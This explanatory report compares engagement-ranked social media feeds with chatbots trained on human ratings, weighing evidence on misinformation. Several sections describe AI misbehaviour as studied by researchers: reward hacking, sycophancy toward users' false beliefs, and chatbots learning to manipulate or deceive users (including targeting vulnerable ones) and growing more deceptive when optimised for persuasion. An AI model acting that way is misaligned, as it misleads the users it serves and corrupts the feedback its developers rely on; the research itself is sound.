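# Engagement Ranking and Training on User Ratings: Does Learned Approval Amplify Misinformation as Feeds Do?

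## How feeds and chatbots use people's reactions

Social media feeds and AI chatbots both depend on records of how people react. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook, X or TikTok shows a user. Software orders the posts largely by predicting which ones the user will click, like, share or reply to, a method called engagement ranking. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies with a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Developers adjust the model partly by recording which of its answers people prefer, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

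Critics have long argued that engagement ranking spreads falsehood, because false posts can draw strong reactions. RLHF also rewards whatever draws a good reaction, so researchers and commentators have asked whether it has the same fault.

### How a feed orders posts

Until 2016 Twitter, now X, mostly showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared. Almost every large platform now ranks posts. A company wants users to come back and see advertisements, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment helps, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). It can, however, record clicks and likes immediately for every post. Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from such moment-to-moment actions, and treats it as a proxy for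 the goals that a platform cannot measure post by post.

X published much of its ranking system in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026) describe its steps in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* For each request, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows. A simple statistical model narrows the pool. A neural network then uses several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past reactions to estimate separate probabilities that the user will like the post, repost it, reply to it, open the author's profile, or give negative feedback. These estimates are based mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts.

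The last step turns the probabilities into one number:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, wₖ is the weight the platform gives that reaction, and Σ means the products are summed over all reactions. Posts with a higher S appear nearer the top, after some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen.

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A political jibe with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, and goes on top. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 5, the photo wins by 0.15 to 0.14, although the posts and the user are the same as before. Li and Gao draw the line in the right place: the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what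 each reaction is worth. X's own weights, which in 2023 valued a reply at 13.5 times a repost, sit outside the main code because engineers change them so often, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score, introduced in 2018, is also a weighted sum of predicted reactions, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. Platforms can also rank posts lower when their classifiers flag them as harmful, but no term in the basic sum measures whether a post is true.

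### How ratings shape a chatbot

After its first round of training, a language model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model's response to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with further training answers in two sentences.

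RLHF is part of that further training, and Lambert divides it into three steps. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Developers now also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and often replace human raters with other AI models. Human reactions are therefore one of several influences on current chatbots.

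Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The record of that choice does not show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the longer reply or liked its modest tone.

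The reward model has to turn many such choices into a score for any new answer. It is usually a language model itself, with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Each answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

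Since only differences between scores count, adding five points to every score changes nothing, and a high reward means only "better than the alternatives." The reward model still learns from a rater's comparison when both answers are wrong.

Chat products also collect single labels, such as a thumbs-up. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive one, given the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta with heart-shaped "Love" reactions. It lists whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and a return to the chatbot the next day as other signals a developer could use. Single labels are easy to collect, but they are more confounded than comparisons of two answers to the same question. A heart may reflect the occasion as much as the answer, and if the developer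 codes every unmarked answer as zero, a missing reaction counts as dislike.

With a reward model in hand, engineers treat the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and shift probability toward answers with high scores. Pushing without limit goes wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

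maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, so a larger β means a harder push toward reward. In Lambert's book, β multiplies the penalty directly, so a larger β means a weaker push.

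In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). An answer with zero probability in the starting model therefore stays at zero whatever its reward. If the starting model gives only two answers to a prompt, A and B, equally often, and A's reward is one point higher, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives A 73% of the time, which is also the share of raters who would prefer A. At β = 3 it gives A 95% of the time. Real training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution.

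Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The system draws N answers from the unchanged language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Like β, N controls how strongly the reward model influences the output, since the top score in a larger pool is likely to be higher. Of all the methods in chatbot development, this one most resembles a feed, because both score a pool of candidates and sort them. If developers then train the model on the winning answers, the method becomes rejection sampling.

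### Engagement, popularity and approval

The word "reaction" covers three kinds of signal. An engagement signal is any recorded response to content, such as a click, reply or return visit. A popularity signal is a count of many people's responses, often visible to later users. An approval signal is a judgement that something is good, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers.

Thousands of people might open a post that falsely reports an actor's death, and hundreds might reply in fury. The post's engagement is high, and so is its popularity signal, the displayed reply count, yet hardly any of those readers would call it a good post. If a chatbot answers a tax question in one line and the satisfied user presses the thumbs-up and closes the window, approval is high but engagement is slight. There is no popularity signal because nobody else sees the exchange.

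Engagement and approval signals overlap, since a like is both an engagement signal and a mild sign of approval. Feeds and chatbots can also each use either kind. Netflix at first recommended films by the star rating it expected a viewer to give, which is an approval signal, and a developer who trained a chatbot on whether users returned the next day would be using an engagement signal.

### Amplified compared with what?

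Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found people using "amplification" in three senses: wider reach than a different design would have given, distribution of any kind, and the display of things a user never asked for. Only the first sense can support a claim that a system makes misinformation more common, because it involves a comparison. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) develop this sense, defining amplification as a change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, with users' behaviour held constant. A claim of amplification should then specify the content, the baseline, the outcome (they favour counting how often people saw the content) and the period.

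Twitter supplied an unusually clean baseline when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016 and kept 1% of users on a chronological one. Researchers could calculate an amplification ratio by dividing the reach of a set of posts in the ranked group by their reach in the chronological group. But a chronological feed is not neutral, because it favours accounts that post constantly and has no defence against spam. Narayanan goes further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *An Introduction to My Project*, and argues that no neutral baseline exists, because today's platforms could not exist in recognisable form without algorithms. Comparisons still need a baseline, but this argument is a good reason to name it each time.

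The natural baseline for a chatbot is the same model before it was trained on ratings. If a chatbot makes false claims in 8% of its answers, that alone isn't evidence of amplification, because the earlier model may have made them in 12%. This comparison is easier to run for chatbots than for feeds, because researchers can give both versions of a model the same prompts, while changing a feed's ranking soon changes what people post.

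### False claims, sycophancy and tone

Misinformation means false or misleading claims. Checking every claim on a platform is impractical, so many studies grade sources instead. Li and Gao, for instance, label a post by the credibility of the website it links to, partly because new claims have not yet been fact-checked when the algorithm has to rank them. This method counts a true story from a disreputable site as misinformation and misses mistakes in reputable newspapers.

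Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues measure it narrowly, as how often a model endorses a false belief that the user states or implies in a prompt. Other researchers also count excessive praise and uncritical moral support, which may involve no factual error.

Suppose a user writes, "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, can't you?" A model that replies "Yes" is both sycophantic and wrong. If the user had asked neutrally which structures are visible from the Moon and the model had named the Wall, the error would be ignorance, because the user had expressed no belief to flatter. The reply "What a lovely question! No, you can't" is gushing but accurate. Ratings can change how often a model does any one of these without affecting the others, so evidence that a chatbot has become more gushing doesn't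 show that it has become less accurate.

### Where the two systems differ

A feed selects from posts that people have already written, so it can raise or bury a false post but cannot write one. People who want a larger audience will, however, learn to write what the ranking favours. A language model writes its own answers, and training can move it toward phrasings that score well but that no person designed. Best-of-N lies in between, because it selects from text that a model has just produced.

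Votes in a feed are often public. Readers can see how many people liked a post before they form their own opinion, so early votes may attract later ones. Raters comparing two chatbot answers normally don't see how others voted, and other users don't see a thumbs-up given in a private conversation.

The raters differ as well. Anyone on a platform can react to a post, and those who do are a self-selected group. Much of the preference data for chatbots comes from paid workers who are given written guidelines, sometimes long ones. Lambert lists as an open question whether these workers follow the guidelines or their own taste. Guidelines can require workers to check facts, but users who tap a heart in a chat app get no such instructions. Han and colleagues want those taps because expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. A chatbot developer who switches from paid comparisons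 to taps is collecting data more like a feed's.

Finally, a feed makes separate forecasts for each user, so two neighbours can see different posts. The standard reward model pools everyone's ratings into a single score, and the resulting policy serves all users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses personalisation to distinguish recommender systems from the feedback loop it studies, in which language models learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. But a shared policy can still fit its answers to the person asking, because the reward model takes the prompt as an input and prompts often reveal what the user believes. If raters tend to favour agreement, a shared reward model can teach the policy to give different answers to people with different beliefs.

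## Three answers to whether the two systems fail alike

People who compare feeds with chatbots disagree about how often raters prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, and about what happens when they do. Pessimists expect chatbots to amplify misinformation, as critics say feeds do, while optimists expect them to undo some of the damage. Other researchers say the training method alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on the ratings and on what else the developer optimises.

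### The failure repeats

The pessimists' argument has four premises:

1. People often reward an answer that pleases or impresses them over one that is true.
2. A model that learns to win good reactions learns whatever wins them, including this lean.
3. Stronger optimisation enlarges the lean.
4. Competition keeps developers from holding back.

If all four hold, a chatbot will make more false claims after training on ratings than it did before, just as critics say an engagement-ranked feed shows more false claims than a chronological one.

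Edwin Chen makes the case against raters. Chen founded Surge AI, which sells human ratings and other training data to AI developers, and previously worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), Chen attacked LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the votes of volunteers, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Chen said these voters skim for two seconds, check nothing and choose whatever looks flashiest, so a developer can climb the leaderboard by adding bold type, doubling the emojis and tripling the length, even if the answer becomes wrong. Chen called this optimising for "the types of people who buy tabloids at the grocery store".

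Chen also explained why developers go along with it. Business customers ask why they should buy a model that is only fifth on the leaderboard, and researchers have told Chen that they will be promoted only if they raise their model's rank, though they expect this to make the model less accurate. Votes can therefore shape a model even if no one trains on them directly, because developers consider the ranking when they choose training data and decide which version to release.

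In the interview, Chen also complains about engagement, recalling that feeds filled with clickbait, bikinis and Bigfoot whenever a platform optimised for it. Chen fears that chatbot companies seeking longer sessions will hook users by telling them they are geniuses. Of these complaints, only the one about wrong answers winning votes concerns misinformation. Emojis and bold type are matters of tone, and calling a user a genius is sycophancy.

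Chen has a commercial stake, since Surge AI sells the careful expert ratings that LMArena lacks and has launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, with expert graders. Chen's remedy is to use experts who check the equations and test the code. If their ratings are good, Chen's complaint applies to careless rating and not to all training on human judgement.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that training a system to maximise a signal gives it an incentive to influence the source of that signal. A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings can earn them by doing the job well or by manipulating the user. Because the problem comes from imperfect feedback, they expect it under any training algorithm, and they expect more powerful algorithms to exploit the imperfections more effectively.

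They list four such imperfections. Users like to have their views confirmed. They rate an answer before any harm from it has appeared. They can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf, such as whether it really booked the flight. And some users reward bad behaviour on purpose. The second and third affect careful, honest people too, so hiring better raters would not remove them entirely. The argument also holds if most people judge well, because a model may learn to recognise, from what users reveal about themselves, the few who reward bad answers, and give bad answers only to them.

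Williams and colleagues give three reasons why companies want to train on users' reactions as well as on paid ratings. The data is free, satisfied users spend more time with the product, and developers can use the feedback to tailor answers to each user. A company could release a model, collect reactions, retrain it and release it again. Recommender systems already work this way, and Williams and colleagues expect similar commercial incentives to push chatbot training in the same direction.

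Pessimists can cite *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) for their premise about competition. A company that writes a more persuasive advertisement gains the sale, while the public bears most of the harm from any deception unless a court finds the company liable. Economists call this a market failure. Each competitor gains by being slightly more misleading than its rivals, and El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom". In their simulations, models trained to win over an audience usually became more deceptive too.

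Their competitors, however, are sellers, election candidates and influencers who use language models to write messages, not chatbot companies. A seller may need to persuade a customer only once, whereas a chatbot company wants subscribers to renew, perhaps after they have discovered some mistakes. Pessimists therefore need a reason to think that chatbot companies face the same temptation. Chen's leaderboard story is one, and a commentary on ArcaMax offers advertising as another: a company that earns more from longer sessions has a motive to flatter, whether its product is a feed or a chatbot.

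### Chatbots do the opposite

The optimists start from the finished product and how people use it:

1. A feed gives each user a different selection of posts, while a chatbot gives most people much the same answer to the same question.
2. Chatbots learn from a vast and largely shared body of text, and their answers lean toward expert opinion.
3. Developers sell chatbots as accurate help, so false answers cost them money.

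Optimists conclude from these premises that people who ask chatbots their questions will come to hold more accurate beliefs about the world and agree with more of their neighbours about it.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that divide people's sense of reality from media that unify it. The printing press divided Europeans in the 16th century by letting Protestants spread their ideas and letting readers compare contradictory texts. Social media does so today by giving members of the same family different versions of events. American network television had a unifying effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, and with so few competitors, a network gained little by being different.

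Matthews puts chatbots in the same class as television. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered no, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers, and attributes the agreement to the very similar text on which all four were trained.

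This explains why chatbots agree with one another, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to be right, since those collections contain rumours as well as textbooks. The philosopher Dan Williams (not the Williams of the feedback study) makes the stronger claim in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He writes that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising" force that shifts it back. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes his commercial argument that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling everyone expert-level intelligence, and that partisan or false answers would spoil the product. Dangerous errors would also expose the companies to lawsuits and damage their reputations. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) likewise argues that AI companies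 have an economic incentive for accuracy that social media companies lack.

El and Zou think falsehood harms the public, while Dan Williams thinks it harms the company. Each may be right about different errors. If a chatbot misstates a tax rule, the user may lose money and blame the chatbot. If it confirms a false rumour about a politician, the user may never suffer for it and may even like the chatbot more.

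Dan Williams also explains the trouble with feeds differently. In the passages Roper quotes, he traces populism's gains on social media to open access rather than viral fake news. Open access let voters see popular views that elites had kept out and made it easier to organise around them. Engagement ranking made matters worse by favouring alarming and divisive messages. On this account, chatbots avoid much of the trouble, however developers use ratings, because the public does not write their answers.

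John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reached a similar position later that month. He groups TikTok with the printing press, which opened publishing to more people, and chatbots with radio and television, whose high costs kept publishing in the hands of elites and experts (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he tested the most widely used chatbots against survey data and concluded that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. This result bears more directly on polarisation than on misinformation, because a moderate opinion can still be false.

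The optimists also have doubts. A medium can bring people together around a slanted consensus. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Dan Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", says that it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots, and warns that experts are sometimes wrong.

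Matthews hesitates most over sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusions is no longer giving everyone the same answer. Matthews suspects that this happens to a minority of users, after they have supplied a lot of context, and that companies will train against it to avoid paying compensation. But a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations already has plenty of context when a new one starts, and one of the reasons Williams and colleagues give for training on user feedback is to fit answers to each person.

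Pessimists and optimists could both be right, because they use different baselines. Suppose a model makes false claims in 5% of its answers before training on ratings and in 8% afterwards, while 20% of posts in a feed on the same subjects are false. Training would have amplified misinformation, but a person who switched from the feed to the chatbot would still see less of it.

### It depends on the ratings and the other goals

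A more conditional view also has three premises:

1. Raters make mistakes, but how often they do so, and in which direction, varies with the raters and the question.
2. Optimisation favours whatever the reward model scores more highly, which may be the true answer or the false one.
3. Developers can reward several qualities at once and decide how much each one counts.

It follows that training on ratings can make false answers more common in one case and rarer in another.

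Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia supply the mathematics for the premise that optimisation enlarges a lean. In their analysis, training amplifies sycophancy roughly when answers endorsing a user's false belief earn more reward on average than answers correcting it. Where raters favour the correction, the same training should make the model less sycophantic. The pessimists may therefore be right about optimisation, but that would not show which way the lean runs.

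Han, Chen and colleagues, the engineers who trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions, treat users' reactions as one of several goals to balance. They used a reward model for hearts alongside others for helpfulness and safety. This arrangement resembles the weighted sum that orders a feed, and a platform could also include accuracy in that sum, so the conditional view applies to feeds as well.

Balancing works only if the other goals add independent information. If hurried raters mark a confident but false answer as helpful, a reward model trained on their ratings will repeat the error in the hearts, and adding its helpfulness score to them will correct nothing. A program that checks a calculation and a fact-checker who looks up a claim do provide independent information, because their results don't depend on how confident the answer sounds.

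Pessimists can also answer that a developer's freedom to choose the weights does not help if the market punishes the careful choice. But Chen said in the same interview that some companies train for leaderboards while others ignore them, that a company's values shape its model, and that he admired Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for its principles. Surge works with all the leading developers, so he was praising a customer. Still, if he is right that companies facing the same market choose differently, competition does not fully determine the outcome.

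### The facts in dispute

The disagreement turns on five factual questions.

1. Does engagement ranking spread more falsehood than a chronological feed would? If it adds little, the pessimists lose their precedent, although chatbots could still go wrong in their own way. Dan Williams would lose less, because he blames open publishing more than ranking.

2. Does one person's vote sway the next? The more that feeds owe their failures to visible counts, which chatbot raters normally lack, the weaker the comparison with chatbots becomes.

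3. How often do people approve of false answers, and do their mistakes lean the same way? Scattered mistakes largely cancel out when a reward model learns from many raters. A shared preference for agreement or confidence does not, and it matters whether expert raters have it too.

4. What does optimisation do to such a lean? Pessimists expect it to grow as developers push harder. Shapira and colleagues expect growth on some prompts and decline on others, so the overall effect depends on how common each kind of prompt is and how large the differences in reward are.

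5. What has happened to models that developers trained on people's reactions? Comparing a model before and after that training tests the pessimists' claim. To test the optimists' claim, researchers have to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise have read, and find out whether users move toward expert opinion or become surer of what they already believed.

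## Whether engagement ranking amplifies falsehood in feeds

Critics who say that feeds amplify falsehood usually make three claims at once: that people share false news more than true news, that ranking algorithms enlarge its audience further, and that users end up with less accurate beliefs. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a rumour can spread quickly through a chronological feed, and an algorithm can show a false story to people who don't believe it.

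Only the claim about sharing has good evidence, mostly from Twitter. Engagement ranking amplifies angry and partisan posts, but researchers haven't shown that it generally amplifies false ones. A small online experiment found that one kind of ranked feed made people's beliefs less accurate, but much larger experiments on Facebook detected no such effect.

### How far false news travels

The best-known evidence on sharing comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced them through Twitter from 2006 to 2017. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, each made up of a tweet making a claim and the chain of retweets that followed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories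 also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less, so popular accounts don't explain the difference. After controlling for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verified status, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so they attribute the difference to human choices.

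Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that novelty influenced users' choices to retweet false rumours, though they do not claim that it causes retweets. For a sample of about 5,000 users, they compared each rumour with tweets the user had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours resembled those tweets less than true ones did. People also replied to false rumours with more surprise and disgust.

About ten of the twelve years the study covers came before Twitter switched to a ranked timeline in 2016, so false stories could spread widely without engagement ranking.

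Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, re-analysed the same cascades and found that true and false cascades of the same size had almost the same shape. Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false cascades had longer chains and more branching, but big cascades tend to have long chains whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is simply more infectious.

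A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect on how many people share a story. In the simplest model of contagion, suppose each person who shares a true story leads 0.5 others, on average, to share it. Starting from one person, the expected number of sharers is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each sharer leads 0.85 others to share it, and the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. The false story gets more than three times as many sharers as the true one, even though no algorithm has favoured it.

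Twitter's data credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a story to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) reports that this inference can introduce large errors, which grow with the size of the cascade. The errors affect the length and shape of the retweet chains more than the number of retweets, so the main Twitter finding is fairly safe from them. A bigger limitation of the Twitter findings is that the true stories in the sample were ones a fact-checker had thought worth investigating, which excludes most ordinary news.

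González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) found in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* that misinformation on Facebook spread more slowly than other posts in 2020. Misinformation relied on long chains of sharing between individuals, while other material mostly went straight from Pages, the public accounts of organisations and celebrities, to their many followers. The researchers think this is probably because Facebook's moderation concentrated on Pages and Groups. Falsehood's advantage on Twitter may therefore not carry over to a platform with different rules.

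### How X's score trades one reaction for another

Even if people start the spread of false news, ranking could make it worse. Li and Gao suggest how this might happen on X. They used the weights X published in 2023, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A like or a repost takes one click, while a reply takes some reading and writing, so Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought. They treat quote posts, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post, the same way.

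X's large reply weight doesn't necessarily protect thoughtful posts, because the score is a sum and other reactions can make up for a lack of replies. Raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points always adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a reply by one point. A post that few people will answer can still rank highly if enough people will click on it.

Suppose a newspaper posts a report on a town council's budget, and a disreputable site posts a claim that the council is secretly bankrupt. The system predicts these reactions:

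| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget report | 3% | 2% | 10% | 0.475 | 0.220 |
| Bankruptcy claim | 1% | 20% | 30% | 0.485 | 0.400 |

With the 2023 weights, the budget report scores 0.405 for replies, 0.02 for reposts and 0.05 for likes, a total of 0.475. The bankruptcy claim has a third of the replies and scores 0.135 for them, but reposts add 0.20 and likes add 0.15, giving it a slightly higher total of 0.485. If X cuts the reply weight to 5.0 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the budget report loses 0.255 and the bankruptcy claim loses 0.085, so the claim's lead grows from 0.01 to 0.18.

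X cut its reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026 and gave quote posts the same weight. Li and Gao tested this change on posts about the 2024 US election and found that it hardly altered the ranking. The correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995, and the exposure of low-credibility sources did not change by a statistically detectable amount. Real posts evidently differ less from each other than the two posts in the table do.

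Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement and found that the kind of engagement differed with the credibility of the linked site. On an average post linking to a low-credibility site, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% on an average post linking to a high-credibility site. The two groups received almost the same number of likes.

Whether this amounts to amplification depends on the baseline. In Li and Gao's comparison, X's rule gives low-credibility sources more exposure than alternatives that hold a post back unless it is likely to draw enough replies and quotes. They do not compare X's rule with a chronological feed. On average, low-credibility posts received only about a third as many views as high-credibility posts. When Li and Gao say that a stricter rule "narrows" the gap between the two groups, they mean that low-credibility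 posts lose exposure relative to the others, which puts them even further behind.

All of these comparisons between rules come from a simulation. Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranker with 18 inputs, where X uses several thousand, and trained it on far less data. Their simulation reproduced the real division of views quite well, giving low-credibility posts 22.1% of views compared with an actual 20.6%. But it estimates only the immediate effect of a new rule, because it doesn't retrain the ranker or let post authors adapt to the new score.

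The labels are a more serious problem for applying the result to misinformation, because Li and Gao graded websites rather than individual claims. They then checked whether the pattern also held for claims. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the posts it rated misleading did not depend especially on likes and reposts. Another 851 posts, to which X users had attached the crowd-written corrections called Community Notes, depended less on quick reactions than similar posts without a note. X's scoring rule may help disreputable sites that attract quick clicks, but the evidence does not show that it helps false claims in general.

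### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Researchers can test an algorithm more directly by comparing its feed with a chronological one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order.

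The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Ranked political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Yet users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Milli and colleagues controlled for whom people chose to follow, so this is good evidence that the algorithm itself amplified hostility, but they did not measure whether the posts were true.

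More recent experiments have found similar effects. William Brady of Northwestern University led one on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement ranking showed people more political content and moral outrage than a chronological feed or a deliberately diversified one, and made them worse at judging social norms. A 2026 study of X found that the algorithm fed users ragebait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). These experiments concern tone and hostility, so they can't establish whether ranking amplifies misinformation.

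Findings on source quality are much less consistent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had X users spend one week with only the ranked timeline and another with only the chronological one. The ranked timeline contained less news, but the news was slightly more reliable. By contrast, Li and Gao cite an observational study by Corsi (2024) as evidence that X amplified low-credibility content. The experiment is better suited to isolating the algorithm's effect because the same people used both timelines, while an observational study has to separate the effect of ranking from that of users' own sharing.

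The largest experiment also gave evidence against the critics, since Facebook's algorithm seemed to make the feed more reliable, though less civil. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which was run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, randomly chosen users got a chronological feed while others kept the normal one. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, as *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports, but cut uncivil content by almost half.

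Guess and colleagues did not report that Meta changed the normal feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to limit news from untrustworthy sources. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that these sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from early November. They conclude that the measures may account for much of the algorithm's apparent advantage, and that the experiment's result may not apply to Facebook in normal times.

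A rough calculation suggests that the criticism weakens the finding without reversing it. The share from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, or 59.1% of the chronological feed's level. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by the full 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological level. This figure is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, the measures covered only part of the experiment, and a surge of election rumours could have distorted the 24% estimate.

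The Facebook result also calls for caution because the normal feed combined predicted engagement with penalties for material that Facebook wanted to limit, while the chronological feed used neither. Predicted engagement might therefore have favoured untrustworthy sources while the penalties more than outweighed that effect. The experiment shows that a ranked feed can contain less misinformation than a chronological one, which is evidence against any claim that ranking always amplifies it, but it leaves open what a feed ranked purely by engagement would have done. Bagchi and colleagues also note that, according to some Facebook employees, the company later dropped the emergency measures to protect its growth.

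In a related experiment, Meta and the outside researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023) for three months. The share of content from untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, Iyer reports. This fits the evidence from Twitter that people's own sharing spreads much of the false news. But removing reshares also took away reliable news, and in one analysis participants ended up knowing less about current events.

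### What feeds do to beliefs

A person can see a false story without believing it, so researchers have to measure beliefs separately. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) did this in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* by building a miniature social network and applying five ranking rules to the same set of votes.

The researchers first recruited 500 Americans, aiming for half liberals and half conservatives, to vote on 72 short posts. The posts paraphrased real ones and covered six topics, with six arguments for and six against on each. Three topics were matters of opinion: content moderation, gender-neutral bathrooms, and whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts about July 2023 that the researchers could later check: whether the S&P 500 share index would end the month lower than it had been at the end of January,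 whether it would be the hottest July on record, and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44%.

Participants could upvote a post, downvote it, or pass. An upvote meant that they agreed with the post or thought more people should see it. The chance of an upvote was 57% for a post that supported what the participant already believed and 24% for one that opposed it. Burton and colleagues then recruited 1,000 new readers and assigned each to one of five feeds. For every topic, readers rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, saw three posts, and rated their belief again.

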